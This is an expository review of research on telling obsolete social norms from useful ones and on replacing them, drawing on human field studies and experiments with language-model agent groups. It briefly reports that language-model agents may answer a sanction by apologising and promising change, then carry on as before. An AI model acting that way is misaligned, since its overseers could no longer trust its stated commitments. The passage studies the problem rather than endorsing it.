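In the naming games, a Llama-3.1 agent whose first partner named a different letter usually switched to that letter in its second meeting. It switched from Q to M 95% of the time and from M to Q more than 99% of the time. A newcomer would therefore probably adopt the group's letter after a single mismatch. But both letters had the same payoff in those games, and nobody knows whether an agent would conform as readily if its instructions said that the other letter now had three times the payoff.

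Researchers could test this by letting groups of agents settle on convention A, then swapping the payoffs of A and B and replacing the agents one at a time. Other groups would start under the new payoffs. If the old groups stayed with A and the new ones chose B, the old groups' history would be the cause of the difference. Researchers should tell only some groups about the new payoffs, because an agent that keeps playing A because it doesn't know the payoffs changed needs different help from one that is waiting for the others to switch.

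Researchers could then find out where the convention is stored by giving some new agents nothing, some their predecessor's memory and some a shared note. They would also need to swap the labels in half of the groups, so that they don't mistake the model's bias toward a letter for the persistence of an old convention.

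## How can an obsolete norm be told from one that still does something?

Comparing old and new groups can show that a norm depends on its history, but not whether the norm has become useless or why members still follow it. Those questions require several tests, because a useful norm and an obsolete one can give the same result on any single test.

### Would anyone gain by leaving?

A natural first step is to compare what the group gets under its present norm with what it would get if everyone switched together. If a joint switch brings no gain, the norm isn't obsolete, however odd it looks. A short trial of the alternative can mislead in either direction. Early results may understate the alternative's value because members need time to learn it, but a trial in a good year will miss any benefit that the old norm brings only in bad years.

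A norm can also benefit some members even when an alternative would raise the group's average payoff. Suppose that under the old norm 16 members get 4 points each and four members get 14, while under the alternative all 20 get 9. The group gains 60 points, but the four lose 5 each. If each of the 16 gave up 1.5 points to compensate them, the 16 would have 7.5 and the four would have 15, so everyone would gain. Without that compensation, the norm still benefits the four, so it isn't obsolete and they have a reason to defend it. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* lists an elite that benefits from the status quo, and uses its wealth to maintain it, among the forces that stabilise a society.

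Researchers also need to know what a member gains or loses by abandoning the norm while others still follow it. A loss means the norm is an equilibrium, but this doesn't show whether it is obsolete, because many useful norms are equilibria too. Researchers can distinguish losses due to reproach from losses due to failing to match the others by measuring the loss both when the others know who deviated and when they don't. It is better to pick deviators at random, because people who volunteer may be unusual, as the risk-tolerant early movers in the colour game were.

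### What do members want and expect?

Payoffs alone can't show why people comply with a norm. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) sets out a way to ask them, using child marriage as an example. It recommends at least five kinds of question, paraphrased here as an interviewer might put them to a father.

| What the question measures | Example |
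|---|---|
| Behaviour | How old were your daughters when they married? |
| Practical reasons | What does a father gain or lose if his daughter marries early? |
| What he expects others to do | Of 100 young married women here, how many married before 18? |
| What he himself approves of | Is it good for girls to marry before 18? |
| What he thinks others approve of | Of 100 older men here, how many think it is good? |

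If fathers have strong practical reasons to marry off their daughters early, this suggests that each is doing what suits him, or following a custom that does. If they strongly approve of the practice themselves, this suggests a moral rule. If neither is true but they expect others to marry off their daughters early, the practice is probably a norm. It is probably a social norm if they also expect others to approve of it. Pluralistic ignorance appears as a gap between what people approve of and what they think others approve of.

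Bicchieri and colleagues expect people to abandon a custom fairly easily once they realise the original reason for it has gone. This may be too optimistic, since some Derung villagers offered equal shares out of tradition even though they preferred another rule.

The answers may be unreliable, especially where the practice is illegal or the interviewer clearly opposes it. If people say they approve of whatever their neighbours seem to approve of, researchers cannot detect pluralistic ignorance. One remedy is to have each person toss a coin in secret, say "yes" on tails whatever they think, and answer truthfully on heads. If 35 of 200 people say "no", about 70 probably disapprove, and nobody can tell what any individual who said "yes" believes. The estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in this example, compared with 7 for a direct question answered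 honestly.

People may also guess carelessly about others, or assume that others think as they do. Paying for correct guesses can help. Bicchieri and Chavez did this in an experiment where one player could split $10 equally, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. On average, these players guessed that 79% of recipients would call the coin toss fair, but only 52% did. About half expected most recipients to reject an offer of $2, but only a quarter of recipients rejected it. Comparing guesses with what recipients said and did shows how far people misjudge both approval and punishment.

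Even accurate answers don't show which belief drives behaviour. To find out, researchers have to change what people expect, or describe a situation in which others behave differently, and see whether people's own choices change.

### Does the norm depend on its history?

New groups that start under today's payoffs show what people would choose without the original group's past. Researchers need many such groups, because any one of them could settle on either action by chance. If most choose the old norm, it may be better than the payoff comparison suggested, or the newcomers may have brought the habit with them, as language models can. *Reading the Room* (2026) addresses the problem of prior habits by using 48 arbitrary norms, some with made-up words, which models have to infer from how a community behaves.

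Another test is to raise the payoff of B until the group leaves A, then lower it again. If the group returns to A only at a lower payoff of B than the one at which it left, it shows hysteresis. However, a group that merely adapts slowly can also produce a gap between these two payoffs. In the 30-day experiment in Spain, contributions took days to decline after the risk fell, so a researcher who changed the risk every day might have mistaken this delay for hysteresis. Repeating the test at half the speed helps, because a gap caused by slow adaptation shrinks, while one caused by hysteresis largely remains.

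New groups may well choose B no matter which of the four causes keeps an old group at A, so testing new groups does little to tell the causes apart. The results of the other tests differ more from cause to cause, though a real group may fit more than one row of the table.

| Why the norm persists | What happens to a lone deviator | What members say privately | Gap between the two paths |
|---|---|---|---|
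| It is still an equilibrium | Loses by failing to match, or through reproach | They want B and know that others do, but expect others to do A | Remains when everyone knows the payoffs and preferences |
| Members misjudge what others want | Meets less disapproval than expected, unless others hide their views by punishing | They want B but think others want A | Shrinks after an anonymous poll |
| Tradition bias | Gains, but few people deviate even in private | They want to do what they have always done | May remain even when nobody's payoff depends on others |
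| Learners never find out | May gain, but hardly anyone tries | They are wrong about today's payoffs | Shrinks when everyone sees the current payoffs |

### An invented case

Suppose a company runs 20 AI agents that pass data to each other. They settled on format A, and then a software update made format B faster. An agent now completes 6 tasks an hour if it and its partner both use A, 9 if both use B, and 2 if they use different formats. These made-up figures illustrate the equilibrium row.

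The operator copies the group, including its memories, and tells every agent in the copy to use B. Output per agent rises from 6 to 9 tasks an hour. In another copy, one randomly chosen agent uses B while the rest keep using A, and its output falls to 2. The agents would therefore gain by switching together, but an agent that switches alone loses 4 tasks an hour.

The operator then questions the agents in a third copy. All 20 know the current payoffs, and 18 prefer B. On average, they guess that 17 of the others prefer B, but they expect all the others to use A tomorrow. Ignorance of the payoffs and misjudgement of the others' preferences are therefore poor explanations for why A persists.

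Next, the operator starts 20 groups with empty memories, and 18 settle on B. Twenty copies of the old group all stay with A. In one more copy, the operator gradually lowers the output from matching on A. The agents keep using A until it yields less than 2, then switch to B and stay there even after A's output returns to 6.

Tradition bias could still explain some of this, so the operator tests for it in a final copy by telling the agents that they will all use B from noon. They all switch. Agents attached to A for its own sake would have resisted, so these agents had kept using A only because they expected the others to.

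With these payoffs the tipping threshold is 4/11, or about 36%, so an agent gains by switching to B once at least seven of its 19 partners use it. If the copy that used only B had completed 5 tasks an hour, there would have been no case for replacing A, although an agent that switched alone would have lost just as much.

### Methods built for artificial agents

Questions about beliefs work less well for agents whose inner workings may be unlike ours. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes criteria based on behaviour alone. A shared pattern is a norm if agents maintain it by affecting what matters to each other, and if similar groups could have settled on a different pattern. To test for a norm, researchers check whether behaviour becomes more uniform, remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other to see whether the pattern disappears, and run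 the system many times to see whether the outcome varies.

Repeated runs can expose wasteful behaviour that only resembles an obsolete norm. High-frequency trading firms, for example, have paid for ever faster links between Chicago and New York. A new cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Anagnou and Salge argue that every market with the same rules produces this race. A slower convention would not hold because the first firm to break it would profit, so ending the race requires different market rules. Pricing algorithms, by contrast, settled on a range of prices in 1,000 runs under identical conditions and punished deviations with price wars.

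The test needs adapting for obsolete norms. If every new group under today's payoffs chooses B, repeated runs give only one outcome. Even if a group already following A would keep following it, that alone would not make A an alternative by Anagnou and Salge's criteria. Researchers would have to start some new groups under the old payoffs, then switch them to today's. Removing rewards and punishments also helps to identify why A persists. If A survives when no agent's payoff depends on what others do, the agents may have a tradition bias or may not know B's current payoff.

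Anagnou and Salge warn that a language-model agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. Researchers should therefore record what agents do as well as what they say.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) uses a different method, removing individual mechanisms from an experiment. Twelve language-model agents, in groups of four, played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent had 10 tokens per round, and each token it contributed became 1.6 tokens shared equally by its group. In the full version, agents discussed what to do, rated each other, and tended to be grouped with agents they rated well. They also answered private questions about what others typically contributed and what one ought to contribute. Other versions left out one or more of these features.

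Adding the private questions raised average contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. The agents saw their earlier answers when they next chose, so the questions changed the behaviour they were meant to measure. Once the questions were in place, discussion and partner choice had no consistent further effect on contributions. Discussion did make agents agree more closely about what others typically gave. By the last three rounds, the standard deviation of their answers was about 0.1 tokens with discussion and 0.3 without.

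An operator should therefore question a copy about an old norm rather than the working group. Muralidharan and colleagues add that the answers depend on the prompt and are not direct evidence of what a model represents internally. The payoffs in their study also never changed. Removing a mechanism can show what sustains a behaviour, but the operator still has to compare payoffs to learn whether the behaviour is worth sustaining.

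Most of these tests are easy to run on software agents. An operator can copy a group with its memories, restart it without them, make one agent deviate, or change the payoffs and restore them overnight. Researchers can't copy a human society or restart it without its past, but they can question people, watch what happens to deviators and try an alternative in a few villages. Occasionally a government changes a payoff and later changes it back, but many other things will have changed in the meantime.

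Copies of software agents have limits too. Anagnou and Salge suggest using logs to reconstruct a deployed system at a given moment, then replaying it with some channels between agents cut. But the replay includes customers and other companies' agents only as records of what they did. They can't react to a deviation that didn't happen in the original run, so the replay may understate the losses it would cause.

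### Rules that only look pointless

In some Latin American groups, people add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. They generally can't explain why, except to say that it is their tradition. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) point out that the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. An interviewer would probably attribute the practice to tradition bias, and a brief trial without ash might reveal no harm.

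A rule can also help a group even when following it has no direct benefit. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who smoke the feathers of their arrows and make far more than they use. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

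In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, staying in a group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members would punish someone who broke an important rule. Members can't be sure how many would, but they learn a little from each interaction. Silly rules add low-stakes interactions. If nine interactions in ten concern silly rules, members see ten times as many potential punishers in the same period as they would with important rules alone.

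The extra information matters most when confidence is low. In the simulations, 60% of members were punishers. A confident member who met one non-punisher would lower their estimate of that share only from 60% to 59%, but after a shock to members' beliefs, the same encounter would lower it to 40%. When silly rules placed little burden on members and applied to nine tenths of interactions, about three quarters of the groups survived 250 time steps after the shock, with an average of 50 of their 100 members remaining. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because staying no longer benefited them.

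When group members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules added costs without providing useful information, and groups with more of these rules shrank and collapsed more often. A payoff comparison made in quiet times could therefore correctly show that such a rule is a burden without showing what it does in a crisis.

Agents may also learn to enforce useful rules by practising on useless ones. In Köster and colleagues' foraging game, one kind of berry was poisonous. Eating it reduced the reward for later berries from 4 to 1, but only after 100 steps, so agents struggled to learn that the berry caused the harm. In some groups, eating the berry also changed the agent's colour as other agents saw it. An agent that punished a marked offender gained 15 points and the offender lost 35, while an agent that punished an unmarked one lost 20.

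*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, reports that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general. Some groups had a second taboo, on a harmless berry, which gave agents more chances to practise and raised the group's overall returns. In the 2020 version, the benefit appears in the middle stages of learning. A pointless rule might therefore matter more to a group with many newcomers than to an experienced one.

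Neither set of simulations included a norm that had once been useful. The environment also showed Köster's agents who had broken a rule, which made enforcement easier than it usually is. Both results are still a reason to test removing a norm before recommending it. An operator could drop the norm in some copies of a group, bring in newcomers, and see whether the group still follows the important rules. Even if it doesn't, a less burdensome rule could give members the same practice and information, so a hidden benefit of this kind is a weak defence of a burdensome norm.

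### Does a weakening norm give any warning?

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change, a pattern researchers call critical slowing down. The conformity model behind the hysteresis loop behaves this way. Suppose *J* is 2 and people expect each round's average choice to match the previous round's. When the two options are equally good, about 17% of a small disturbance remains after one round and less than 1% after three. When the new option's advantage is 1, just short of the point where the old norm collapses, about 71% remains after one round and 36% after three.

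Someone who wants to replace a norm could take slow recovery as a sign that a push might succeed. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* (2025) calls such signs "early opportunity indicators".

Evidence that warning signals precede shifts in norms comes mainly from simulations. Smaldino and Marghetis found slower recovery and other warning signals before sudden shifts in models of social interaction, and *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points* (2020) found them in a model of vaccination with a social norm. Evidence from real systems is harder to interpret. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (2024), Dakos, Boulton and colleagues reviewed 229 empirical studies, 12% of them in the social sciences. Across all fields, 68% reported that the signals worked, but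 most studies examined changes already known to have happened, and failures may have gone unpublished.

A much larger test used r/place, an online event in which millions of Reddit users drew on a shared canvas and groups fought over the space. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, tried to predict when one picture would suddenly replace another. Their machine-learning system far outperformed the standard signals. It detected half of the cases in which a change was less than 20 minutes away and gave false alarms in 3.6% of the others. If a change were that close in 1 of every 100 cases, the system would give about seven false alarms for each correct warning. For 27% of the changes, it did no better than chance.

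Slow recovery can also have other causes. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, note that some systems slow down without changing abruptly, and others change abruptly without slowing down. A committed minority might overturn a norm without any such slowing, since a large push can dislodge a state that recovers quickly from small ones. The age of a norm may also matter. Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four agents with ones that expected lower contributions. Newcomers introduced at round 20 had almost fully adapted within five rounds, but those introduced at round 10 had not.

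None of these studies shows that slower recovery predicts when a real social norm will change. A tipping threshold calculated from known payoffs was a better predictor in the colour game, but outside the laboratory researchers seldom know the payoffs well enough to calculate one.

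## How can an obsolete norm be replaced?

The right remedy depends on why the norm persists. People who don't know the current payoffs may change once they learn them, but people who are waiting for each other need a way to change together, and people who are attached to a tradition may not want to change at all. Much of the field evidence comes from campaigns against footbinding and female genital cutting. Both practices harmed girls from the start, so neither fits the definition of an obsolete norm well, but campaigners faced the same difficulty, since a family that stops alone may suffer for it.

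### Switching together

If a norm persists only because it is an equilibrium, the most direct remedy is for everyone to switch at once. Sweden did this early on 3 September 1967, when all traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right. People in neighbouring Norway and Finland already drove on the right, but no Swedish driver could safely switch alone. With a simultaneous change, nobody had to go first, so there was no tipping threshold to reach. About 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum, but the government later went ahead with it.

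A set date works when an authority can reach everyone and enforce the change, which is much harder with marriage customs than with traffic. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 and failed entirely, despite severe penalties (Mackie 1996, *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*). Another edict failed in 1847. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they thought it necessary for a proper marriage, so a family risked its daughter's prospects if it obeyed the ban while others did not.

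In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Larger societies adopted the same pledge. One of them, set up by Chinese reformers in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

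The promise about sons makes the pledge more than a statement of opinion because it guarantees the daughters some possible husbands. If pledgers play B in the handshake game after the payoff shift and everyone else plays A, pledgers do better by keeping the pledge once more than a quarter of their meetings are with each other. Twenty families in a district of 2,000 can therefore abandon the norm if they deal mainly with each other.

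Mackie predicted that pledges would also help to end infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting. He later reported that villages in Senegal, beginning with Malicounda, had devised their own public pledges without knowing of his theory.

Other researchers doubt that pledges ended footbinding. *Economic correlates of footbinding* analyses interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women from inland, mostly rural China. Women who had done handwork as girls, especially for sale, were more likely to have had their feet bound. Knowing as a girl that the government had banned the practice made no difference. Melissa Brown, who worked on the study, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that a daughter's work fed her and more than one other family member. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates argue that binding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave, and that it died out when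 factories made this work worthless. On this account, footbinding ended because its payoff disappeared, and families did not need to give it up together.

The two accounts may describe different families. The interviews include few elite women and cover inland areas, where the custom lasted decades longer than in the cities and on the coast. The pledge societies had their headquarters in Shanghai, and one of them aimed at the elite. Still, the economic evidence weakens one part of Mackie's argument. Earlier research on the same interviews found that, for most women, bound feet made no significant difference to their chances of marrying or of marrying into a richer family, although women still believed that they did. If so, many parents were trying to avoid a penalty that did not exist, and better information might have helped them as much as a pledge.

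### Paying people to switch for a while

Because of hysteresis, a temporary incentive may be enough to replace a norm. In the handshake game, someone who plays B alone gives up a payoff of 1, so a bonus of slightly more than 1 per meeting would make it worthwhile to switch even alone. Once more than a quarter of the group plays B, the bonus can stop, because the others will gain by switching without it.

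In a 2006 study, Jordi Brandts and David Cooper examined groups that had settled on low effort in a game where the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's payoff. Raising the reward for coordinating on high effort increased effort, and a large raise worked no better than a small one. When the experimenters later lowered the reward, the groups mostly kept up their effort.

Payment can also weaken the example that early movers set. *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which people earn respect by doing something admirable. A reward makes it look as if they did it for the money, and this effect is strongest when few people do it, as at the start of a norm change. This may be one reason rewards for early movers had only mixed success in the colour game.

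### A committed minority

Some people will follow a new norm no matter how much they lose by it. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how many such people it takes to replace a group's norm. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs tried to give the same name to a pictured face, gaining money if they matched and losing some if they did not. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

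In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

Both names paid the same, so someone who knew how many people used each would have switched only when half the group had. A quarter was enough because people judge by a limited number of recent meetings. The researchers' model fits best when people remember about 12. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, there is a 5% chance that at least half of someone's last 12 partners used it. If 15% use it, the chance is only 0.5%. Each person who switches after such a run makes others more likely to meet enough users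 of the new name to switch too. When people remember fewer meetings, these chance runs are more common, and in the model a smaller share of the group is enough to replace the old name.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. It matches the threshold of 1/4 in the handshake game only by coincidence, since that threshold comes from the game's payoffs. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) reports theoretical predictions for other settings that range from 3% to 40%. It adds that most of the models behind these predictions describe conventions, where people care only about what others do. Nobody in the experiment thought it wrong to call a face by another name. A norm that people believe in may take a larger minority to replace, as it did in some groups of language models.

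### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Accurate figures may be enough to replace a norm when people misjudge what others want. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives did. The men came in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhood, and each knew 15 of the others on average. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many in their group had agreed.

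The researchers told half of the men the true figure. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either by telephone from home or, for 20% more pay, face to face in a shopping mall. Before making the offer, the company told some of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

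| Outcome | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home 3–5 months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

These are large effects for one sentence of information. Only husbands who had underestimated support became more likely to sign up, as one would expect if the correction caused the change. The sample was too small to show whether more wives ended up in work. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women's employment, but finds a markedly different pattern for questions about its effect on the family. A man who underestimates his neighbours' support for women's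 employment may therefore be right about another of their beliefs that still holds him back.

Correcting beliefs about what others support has also reduced infibulation, the most severe kind of female genital cutting, in Somalia. There, 98% of women have undergone some form of cutting. Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues report in *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination* that people overestimated their community's support for infibulation, and that correcting this belief made the practice 39% less likely two years later. The study covered 4,230 households in 141 communities, according to Trinity College Dublin. Many families switched to a milder form, though more parents also planned not to cut their younger daughters at all.

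The same experiment tested a public declaration. At a community meeting, everyone willing to abandon infibulation stepped into a circle drawn on the ground. The declaration reduced infibulation only in communities where people had expected wide support. Elsewhere fewer people stepped forward, which confirmed the onlookers' doubts. An organiser who isn't sure of a good turnout should therefore probably begin with an anonymous poll, which also helped the groups in the colour game.

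A lighter correction had less effect in Ethiopia. In *Does it matter what others think?*, Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 parents, who tended to overestimate local support for female genital cutting. Interviewers later read some of them a short statement about how many people in a nearby community opposed it. The share of fathers who planned to cut a daughter fell by 8 percentage points, but mothers' plans stayed the same. It is unclear why the fathers' plans changed, since neither parent's beliefs about their own community did, and the result is only partly robust to corrections for testing several outcomes. The men in Riyadh were told about the other people in the room, which is probably more persuasive than a figure from a nearby community.

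Learning that more people than expected will take part in a change can even discourage someone from joining, if the change does not require people to act alike. Before a protest in Hong Kong, researchers told some potential participants how many others planned to go. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that people who learned that more would go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they felt less needed.

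### When people value the tradition itself

Pledges and polls give people with a tradition bias no reason to change. One suggestion is to change the default, so that following the usual practice means doing the new thing. Most of the Derung partnerships that shared equally had never discussed it, so a village could announce that harvests will be divided according to labour unless the partners agree otherwise. No one has tried this. *Social norm change* (Andrighetto, Gavrilets and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study in which Americans who learned that their state had passed a renewable energy mandate believed that more residents supported it. An official rule can therefore change what people think others want, but someone who follows tradition for its own sake might ignore the rule.

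Another suggestion is to keep the tradition and remove the harmful part. In Sierra Leone, genital cutting is part of Bondo, the ceremony through which girls enter a women's society and learn skills for adult life. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a trial in which some communities chose another sign to replace the cut and kept the rest of the ceremony. Three years later, girls there were 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to have been cut, a fall of about 23%. But the fall was just as large in communities that had only discussed the pros and cons of cutting. The new ceremony may have worked because it let people keep their tradition, or because any series of meetings about cutting makes people reconsider it.

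This is the closest thing to direct evidence, but it concerns a ceremony that also brings girls friends and status. No trial has identified people who would follow a norm only because it is old, even in private and to their own disadvantage, and then tried to change their minds.

Attacking a tradition from outside can strengthen it. In 1956 a council of local men in the Meru district of Kenya banned genital cutting. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) recount in *The promise and the peril of using social influence* that many people saw the council as a tool of the colonial government. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades.

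Efferson and colleagues model such cases with two groups whose members tend to copy their own group and avoid what is common in the other. When an intervention persuades some families to stop, fewer others follow if people care more about differing from the other group. The two groups can end up with opposite practices, with one keeping the harmful tradition to distinguish itself.

An experiment published in 2022 by Sönke Ehret and colleagues found that political images can keep a group from replacing an outdated norm. Participants had an incentive to make the same choice, and after they had established a norm, the payoffs changed to favour a new one. Groups that chose between neutral labels moved quickly to the new norm. Other groups had the same payoffs, but their options carried political images from around the 2020 American elections. These groups failed to move together and kept disagreeing,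 which lowered their payoffs.

### Why followers may not follow

A campaign that relies on tipping assumes that once enough families have changed, the rest will follow. Researchers disagree about whether genital cutting works this way. If it were a simple coordination norm, nearly every family in a community would cut or nearly none would. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a 2015 study by Efferson and others of 45 communities in Sudan, which found neither this pattern nor a sharp divide between cutting and non-cutting communities. A 2020 study by Lisa Novak in Burkina Faso found evidence of a tipping point in some communities but not others. In 13 West African countries, differences among households and individuals accounted for 87% of the variation in the practice's persistence.

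Families may still take each other's choices into account. An Egyptian radio campaign about the health risks of cutting made girls 13% less likely to undergo it, but women exposed to the campaign also received a 25% lower bride price, which suggests the marriage market still penalised them. In rural Ethiopia, however, a study that Gichohi and colleagues cite found no link between cutting and bride price, so the strength of the penalty seems to vary from place to place.

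Efferson and colleagues show that a norm can persist even when everyone wants to conform, because people differ in how many others must change before they will. Suppose a community has 100 families, and the first will stop female genital cutting once one other family has, the second once two others have, and so on. If a programme persuades the 20 most willing families, the change stops there, because the next family needs 21 others to have stopped. If it instead persuades every fifth family, from the most willing to the most reluctant, the 16 remaining families that needed 20 or fewer others to stop will follow at once. That brings the total to 36, and the change continues until all 100 have stopped.

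Campaigners often do the opposite and start with the people most open to change. Persuading the most reluctant families would work even faster in this example, but a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities confirmed that they are also the least likely to listen. If the programme approaches every fifth family and all those in the more reluctant half refuse, the change stops at 50. Efferson and colleagues conclude that a random sample is the safest target, especially when people associate mainly with others who think alike. Their simulations also show that how attitudes are distributed at the start usually matters more than anything the programme does. Where most people strongly favour the practice, hardly anyone follows the people the programme persuades.

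Trials can fail for this reason or because the programme persuades too few people. The Tipping Point Initiative in rural Bangladesh tried to reduce child marriage by working with several parts of each community at once. In a trial with 51 communities, it had no significant average effect on behaviour.

A less harmful alternative can make the first step away from a norm easier, but change may stop there. Suppose switching directly from the old practice to the new one gains a family 2 points but loses it 2.5 through disapproval, while switching to a halfway practice gains 1 and loses 0.8. The family will take the half step. The second half step would also gain 1, so the family will take it if disapproval loses it another 0.8, but not if the loss is 1.2. *A stepping stone approach to norm transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) applies a model of this kind to Somalia, where most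 families moved from infibulation to a milder form of female genital cutting in the 1990s. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that all three of their tests predict that the milder form will remain the norm unless something else changes.

### Changing a convention among AI agents

An operator has more control over software agents than any government has over families, so some of these remedies should be easier to apply to agents, though most are still proposals.

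| Remedy | What researchers have tested | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed agents | Minorities that overturned conventions in simulations and among language models | Using them to replace a convention after its payoff has fallen |
| One update for all agents | Joint switches among people | Switching a working group of agents on a set date |
| Clearing or editing shared memory | The effect of shorter memories in simulations | Deleting old entries from a group that has settled |
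| A reason and review date with each rule | How people pass on rules with and without reasons | Doing this in agents' notes |
| Bringing in newcomers together | Minorities added to human groups | Replacing several agents at once to end an old convention |

Updating all agents at once is comparable to Sweden's switch to driving on the right. Developers often release an update to a few users first to limit the damage from any faults. But if the update changes a convention, the few updated agents would mostly meet agents that still play A, and the operator would wrongly conclude that B is worse. A better pilot would update a cluster of agents that deal mainly with each other. Other companies' agents won't receive the update, so their owners would have to agree on a date to switch.

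In the simulations in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026), memory makes a convention harder to replace. Agents adopt whichever of two behaviours has been more common around them, counting both the current step and a number of past ones. Committed agents move through the network and always follow the alternative to the existing convention. In many versions of the model they eventually convert everyone, and they do so sooner if they move more.

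Clearing the agents' memories removes that inertia, and in the handshake game it also tends to favour the better norm. Suppose agents with empty memories choose at random at first, so about half play B. After the payoff shift, this exceeds the threshold of 1/4, so the group moves to B. Before the shift, the threshold was 3/4, so a reset would have led the group back to A, which was then better. But a reset would end cooperation in the earlier game where cooperating is worthwhile only if two thirds of the others do it, because only about half the group would cooperate at first. A reset would also not help if the model itself is biased towards the old convention.

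A less drastic option is editing, where an operator deletes the record of what others used to do but keeps the facts about each action's payoff. To make later edits easier, each shared rule could include its reason and a review date, such as "Use format A because the billing system cannot read B. Check after the next billing update." An agent that reads this can connect news about the billing system to the rule, while a Glerk who had heard only "don't eat the berries" could not make such a connection. The review date is for rules whose reason can disappear without any news. Agents may well ignore such labels, though, since asking them to mark verified rules in Liu's handoff notes did not help.

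The operator can also choose how many newcomers to bring in at once. Suppose ten agents play A after the payoff shift, and the operator replaces one with an agent committed to B. Each of the other nine now has one partner out of nine who plays B. They average 0.89 by playing A and would get 0.33 from B, so none of them switch. If the operator instead replaces three agents, each of the remaining seven has three partners out of nine who play B. That share is above the threshold of 1/4, so they would average 1 from B and only 0.67 from A. They switch, and from then on everyone gets 3.

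The three newcomers must be committed, because each has only two partners who play B and would at first do better with A (0.78 against 0.67). Committed agents could also arrive one at a time and keep playing B until the third arrives. Newcomers who only have a habit of playing B must arrive together, like the group of four in the earlier example.

### Who may start a change?

Anything that makes a bad norm easier to replace can make a good one easier to overturn. Payoffs give a good norm some protection, but only if agents know them and act on them. Once the ten agents have settled on B, it would take seven agents committed to A to bring the others back. Three wouldn't be enough, because the others would then get 0.33 from A and 2 from B. Shymanski's agents look only at what is common around them, so a committed minority can convert them to a worse convention as well as a better one.

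A simultaneous update lacks this protection because it can install any convention, and a false poll lacks it too. Centola and colleagues point to the Chinese government's use of paid commenters who pose as ordinary users to steer online discussion. On a platform where anyone can register agents, one company or attacker could register enough to make up a quarter of a group, the share needed to change a convention.

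Operators have to decide who may change a shared rule, and it would be unwise to include everyone who can write to the shared memory. They could let any agent propose a change, test it in a copy of the group, and leave the decision to someone who would not gain from the change. They could also limit how many agents one owner may bring in at a time, although this would slow useful changes too. If a change is a mistake, the group may not return to the old norm by itself, so operators should keep the old rules and memories and be ready to restore them for everyone at once.
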